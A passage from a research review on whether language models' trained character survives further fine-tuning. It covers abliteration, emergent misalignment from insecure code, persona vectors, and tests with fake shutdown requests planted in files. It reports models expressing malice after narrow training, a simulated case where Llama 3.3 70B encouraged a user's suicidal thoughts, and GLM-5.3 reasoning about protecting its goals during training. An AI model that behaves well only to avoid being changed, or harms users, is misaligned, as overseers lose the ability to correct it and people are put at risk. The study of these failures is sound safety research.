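The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests, which the models should have ignored, in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes and Qwen for none. Across the seven models, those that complied more often with unverified shutdown requests on the same set of tasks also tended to stop more often for fakes (rank correlation of about 0.74). Seven models are too few to be sure of this relationship, but it suggests that some apparent obedience to an operator is a readiness to stop for anyone. A fine-tune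 that stops more reliably than its parent might only have become more willing to stop for anyone.

### The tests that are missing

The intervention evidence favours treating refusal and agreement as separate dispositions, though they may be linked when a user applies pressure. There is too little evidence to tell whether obedience is separate from the other two. Most studies measure only the trait that the training was meant to change and perhaps one other.

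The table shows how each kind of change affects refusal, agreement and obedience. "Measured" means someone tested the trait directly, "inferred" means the evidence comes from a related test, and "untested" means there seems to be no published result.

| Intervention | Refusal | Agreement | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | Measured: falls sharply | Inferred: may rise, from lower truthfulness scores and more optimistic bets | Measured for output format only: little change |
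| Benign fine-tuning on instructions | Measured: often falls | Untested | Untested |
| Roleplay training | Measured: falls, by very different amounts for different characters | Inferred: depends on the character, from tests of prompted personas | Measured for imitating a role: rises |
| Warmth training | Measured: little change when the data include refusals | Measured: rises slightly | Untested |
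| Training on mostly disagreeing examples | Untested | Measured in one small experiment: falls | Untested |
| Adding a sycophancy feature during sycophancy training | Measured: no consistent change for plain requests, recovery under pressure | Measured: falls | Untested |
| Training on conflicting instructions | Untested | Untested | Measured: rises toward the system prompt |

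## How well does a trained character survive further training?

Removing a model's refusals, making it warmer or giving it new opinions can all have side effects, which vary widely between models. Predicting them requires some idea of what post-training builds. The three main accounts of this may each be right about a different part of a model's behaviour.

According to the thin-layer account, post-training changes how a pretrained model talks and little else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preference training had an early reputation as "just style transfer", but argues that style is closely tied to content and that good preference training also raises scores on popular tests. In the safety version of the account, post-training mostly changes the first few words of a reply to a harmful request. If this account is right, further training should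 wear the layer away and expose the base model.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, training examples also teach the model what the Assistant is like, and training in a narrow behavior that doesn't fit that character could change its other behavior too. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

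On the separate-habits account, a model learns to refuse, hedge and agree more or less independently, so a fine-tune changes only the habits that its data exercise.

| Account | After ordinary training | After narrow harmful training | After removal of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin layer | Behaviour slides back toward the base model | The same slide, whatever the topic | The base model's willingness returns |
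| Persona selection | Little change if the data suit the Assistant | Many traits shift together | Other traits may shift to match |
| Separate habits | Only the habits in the data change | Damage stays close to the topic | Little else changes |

The modified models offer some support for each explanation. An uncensored Llama 2 was about as toxic as its base model, as the thin-layer account predicts. Training a model as Freddy Krueger reduced its refusals far more than training one as Queen Catherine did, which fits persona selection. Sycophancy training had no consistent effect on refusals of plain requests, as we'd expect if sycophancy and refusal were separate habits.

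OpenAI's models also seem to have a collection of separate habits more than a single character. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared how models from o3 to GPT-5.5 scored on a large set of alignment tests. If one character drove all the results, a model that did well on one test should do well on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was only 0.107, though chance would rarely have produced more than 0.03. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with at most about 21% expected by chance. The test results are therefore only weakly related, though the true link could be stronger because noise in the tests would hide part of any common factor.

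### Malice from insecure code

The most striking support for persona selection is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and a few expressed pleasure in human suffering. *Nature* published the work in 2026, along with the referees' reports in a *Peer Review File*.

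In one control, the training code was still insecure but the user had asked for it to be, and the malice didn't appear. So insecure code alone doesn't produce it, and what the code implies about its author seems to matter. Someone who plants a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious, but writing one on request is just being helpful. One referee suggested that, intuitively, training strengthens the motive that the code implies. Another thought this read too much into the result, since a harmless request may only have given the model a harmless context to respond to.

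The second referee also argued that the refusal direction already explained the effect. If refusal depends on one shared direction, narrow training can weaken it everywhere. But that would explain why a model answers harmful requests, not why it expresses malice unprompted when there is nothing to refuse. The paper also found differences between its models and ones trained simply to comply with harmful requests. Abliterated models, which have had the refusal direction removed, provide an informal check. The researchers who measured their side effects weren't looking for malice, but they would probably have noticed if the models had expressed it.

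The loss of a thin layer of safety training doesn't easily explain emergent misalignment either, because the effect also appeared in base models, which had no such training. The referee objected that the base-model test used a very different context from the main test.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four large models and trained matching controls on secure code. GPT-4o scored the alignment of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

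| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

These scores probably overstate how badly the models behave in general, because Betley and colleagues' eight original questions bring out the effect unusually well. On a further set of preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers around 3% of the time or less, according to the *Peer Review File*. Some training data also fails to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues had induced it with lists of numbers that carry negative associations, but *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that such lists did not work on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

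### What happens to the helpful assistant

If training on bad advice brings out a different character, the old one should weaken. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) looked for signs of this. It used a sparse autoencoder with two million features to compare models' activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then examined the 1,000 features that had weakened most.

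Turning some of these features back up made the misaligned models behave well again. The feature that had weakened most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, worked best. In every misaligned model tested, restoring it left fewer than 1% of answers misaligned and fewer than 1% incoherent. This feature is most active in conversations on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and on web pages it responds to text that explains how to do something.

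This suggests the misaligned models could still play the helpful assistant. The autoencoder was built from the activations of GPT-4o's base model, so the feature probably existed in some form before post-training, as persona selection would predict.

However, losing the assistant character doesn't seem to be enough to make a model malicious. When the researcher turned down the features that best restored good behaviour, many of them did little to misalign the original model, whereas turning up features for misaligned characters readily misaligned it. A roleplay fine-tune could therefore move far from the assistant's manner without becoming hostile. The feature labels are also somewhat uncertain, since GPT-5 helped to interpret the features. The ten that best restored good behaviour include one for sad news and one for quotations in official announcements, neither of which sounds much like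 an assistant.

### Cruder and less stable characters

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training both replaces a model's character with another and damages its general ability to play characters. They had each model answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, answering every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale or the other. The share rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona. The measure is

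robustness = 1 / average spread of repeated answers

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered robustness by 75% on average across the four models, which means the spread became about four times as wide. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered it by 60%, which makes the spread about two and a half times as wide. The share of the damage that comes from fine-tuning in general therefore depends on the measure. That share is four-fifths of the lost robustness (60 points out of 75) but half of the added spread (1.5 out of 3).

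Most of the answers that varied after training on secure code did so by a single point, while those that varied after training on insecure code more often did so by two or more. General damage to the models is an unlikely cause, because none of the four lost a detectable amount of general knowledge, and all three versions of GPT-4o got a simple lookup task right 300 times out of 300.

It's less clear that the models became worse at telling characters apart. On the questionnaire, the differences between characters' average answers grew by an average of 70%. But a model that answers 0 or 5 where it used to answer 2 or 3 will tend to produce larger differences, even if it portrays its characters in less depth.

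The evidence for blurring comes from inside one model, Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente prompted it with 1,000 personas and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along:

effective directions = (sum of variances)² / sum of squared variances

The personas varied along fewer effective directions after insecure training than in the original model or the secure control, most clearly in the final layers. The number of effective directions depends on how evenly the variance is spread. Four directions with equal variance count as 4, but if one has nine times the variance of each of the others, they count as only 1.7. There was only one training run of each kind, so another random seed might give a different result.

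### Measuring how far a character has moved

Checking every fine-tune with a questionnaire is slow, so researchers have looked for measures of character inside the model. The most widely used are persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations as the trait's direction. These directions predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality and could be used to control the change.

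*Where is the Mind?* explains why the effects of narrow training spread. A model needs a fairly specific change to learn to write insecure code only when someone asks for code. Moving the whole model along an "evil" direction also makes insecure code more likely, and that change is easier to reach through training.

Harmless data can move a model along these directions as well. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on advice written by people and calculated

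drift = (average position of new replies − average position of original replies) / spread of original replies

The original model processed both sets of replies, so they were measured the same way. The new replies scored 2.4 units higher on impoliteness, 2.1 on apathy, 1.6 on humour and 1.5 on evil. If the original scores followed a bell curve, the average new reply was ruder than about 99% of the original ones. People often give advice more bluntly than chatbots do, and an "evil" direction may partly measure bluntness.

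The paper warns against treating the names of its directions as psychological assessments. Its sycophancy direction was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing replies centred on pushback from replies with none (AUROC 0.57). Anyone who wants to know whether a fine-tune flatters its users should still test it with a question like the one about umbrellas.

Fine-tuning might also change what a direction means inside the model, which would make readings taken before and after impossible to compare. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, leaves open whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning.

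Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits during fine-tuning, including sycophancy, honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). A single axis explained 78.6% of the differences in how the models moved. Models that moved along it mainly became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The axis remained dominant after the researchers corrected for overlap between the seven trait directions, which could have produced such an axis artificially.

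The traits moved together, as persona selection predicts. But in Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on school maths moved the model in almost the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, only less far. Part of the common axis may therefore reflect what any fine-tuning does to a chat model. Distance along the axis also didn't reliably predict behaviour. Two Llama runs had moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. All seven traits together separated dangerous runs from safe ones much better.

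Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured character differently, by asking how far a model is from its usual self. They had three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each. Then

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the roles

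This closely matches the main way the roles differ. Bards and ghosts are near one end and evaluators and reviewers near the other, with the default Assistant almost at the edge.

The Gemma base model organised the same role-played text in almost the same way, so post-training doesn't seem to create this arrangement of characters. Some of it may form very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) could already distinguish trait directions such as "evil" and "sycophantic" at its first OLMo-3 checkpoint, after 0.2% of the pretraining text. These directions kept changing for much of pretraining before they settled.

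When Lu and colleagues gave models a role and then sent them a harmful request, models that had moved further from the Assistant persona complied more often, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered. Models playing demons complied more than those playing angels, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

### Can training make a character last?

In the most direct attempt, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI described 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations in 12 domains, each with criteria for a good reply. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing but only standard data.

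The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Training on the same conversations with a general reward for helpfulness instead of the criteria produced no significant gains, so the conversations alone did not account for the improvement.

To see whether the improvement would last, they fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with those of a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning.

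| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other topics in the model with beneficial-trait training. That training may have anchored the Assistant character more firmly, so that bad medical advice no longer brought out a different one. It may also have made medical advice a more separate habit.

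The comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, any long course of reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behaviour in the same way. Applying the same harmful fine-tuning to the comparison model trained on standard data would settle this.

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried to teach small models a safe character instead of a list of refusals. They had a language model invent a kind, honest and principled person, then answer about 600 questions from personality and values surveys as that person. They also turned the questions into everyday scenarios, such as meeting the neighbours after a move, and added 240 harmful requests that the character declines. The control data paired the same harmful requests with standard refusals and included enough ordinary conversations to match the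 length of the character data.

They then tested whether the models stayed safe when their replies had already been started with an agreement to help. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Original | Standard safety training | Safe-role training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma2-2B (base) | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
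| Llama3.1-8B (base) | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| LRC-4B (base) | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat) | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (chat) | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

Safe-role training did much better than standard training on all four base models. Of the two chat models, it made one worse than the original and left the other about the same. This limits its use for community fine-tunes, which start from chat models. The results also show only how well a model resists a bad opening, not whether its character survives another round of training.

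In the control, which had no forced opening, standard training on those 240 refusals cut the Llama base model's harmful compliance from 68.0% to 3.1%. If a base model can learn to refuse from so few examples, the quick return of refusal after benign fine-tuning could partly be relearning from scratch rather than recovery. But Guo and colleagues restored refusal with only ten examples, which still suggests that some of the original refusal training had survived.

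Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones, into each of three small chat models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model answered prompts in character, and the small model was trained to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those too.

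In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the character-trained model wrote the second, and a classifier was used to identify the character from the second reply. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 0.95 after the full training and 0.66 to 0.84 when the training left out material the model had written about its character. Including that material seems to have made the character more stable. When told to stop role-playing, models were also less likely to drop a trained character than one set by a system prompt.

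The results above concern prompts, but the same experiment also shows how easily further training can replace a character. Three developers had given their models noticeably different characters, and the models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three learned the loving character through a small add-on, they were much more alike, with an average correlation of 0.87.

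Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of capability from the training except in a deliberately malicious character, but the Qwen model's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. These losses are about as large as those from recent abliterations, although the Llama and Gemma models showed nothing comparable.

A developer can also hold a character in place while the model is running. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis:

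new position = the larger of the current position and the minimum

Activation capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on four capability tests. But the cap isn't part of the weights, so people who download the model can leave it out.

Tamper-resistant weights are meant to preserve a model's safeguards through later fine-tuning. One approach is to simulate that fine-tuning during the original training and adjust the model until its safeguards survive. But a developer can simulate only some of the ways people might retrain a model, so a safeguard may hold in the developer's tests and fail against an untested method. A more realistic goal is to make safeguards harder to remove. Weights that resist harmful changes may also resist useful ones, which would hinder the many people who fine-tune models for ordinary tasks such as sorting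 support tickets.

### Does fragility matter if anyone can retrain the weights?

A sceptic might say that none of this is surprising, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to do almost anything. A character that breaks under deliberate retraining wasn't necessarily badly trained, and it could still be stable in ordinary use.

The success of abliteration shows that refusal is easy to remove by deliberately editing a model. It doesn't show that an unmodified model will gradually stop refusing, or that its other traits are as easy to remove.

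People who fine-tune on harmless data aren't trying to remove a model's refusals, but refusal still weakened in 84 of Cao and colleagues' 138 benign fine-tunes, even though probes could still detect that the requests were harmful. Other parts of a model's character can change too. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, training on secure code lowered the alignment scores of both Qwen models, by 11 and 5 points. Training on good medical advice made two Qwen models' role-played answers 26% less robust, and a hospital that fine-tunes a model on such advice has no reason to expect either change.

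Models can drift from their trained character without further training. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed close to their Assistant character during coding and writing, but conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The drift may also be easy to reverse, because how close a model stayed to that character depended mostly on the latest message. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its character.

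A narrower version of the objection still holds. Plenty of ordinary training does little harm. Training on secure code barely changed either GPT model's alignment scores, and training on school maths weakened refusal in only one of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested. A developer can't predict which harmless datasets will do damage from how easy deliberate removal is, and can only find out by testing harmless datasets, preferably with several random seeds.

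Developers also keep training their own models, and a model's reasoning could affect the results of that training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes an example from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. In transcripts of standard tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes considered that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took that into account when deciding what to do.

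In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it thought its developer wanted. A model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well in training only to avoid being changed. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning. They did not show that it changed the outcome of any training.

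Even if a model could preserve its character by reasoning about its answers during training, this would offer little protection against most community fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model's own answers determine how its weights change, so reasoning about those answers can affect the result. Someone who trains on a fixed set of conversations or edits the weights directly doesn't use the model's answers.
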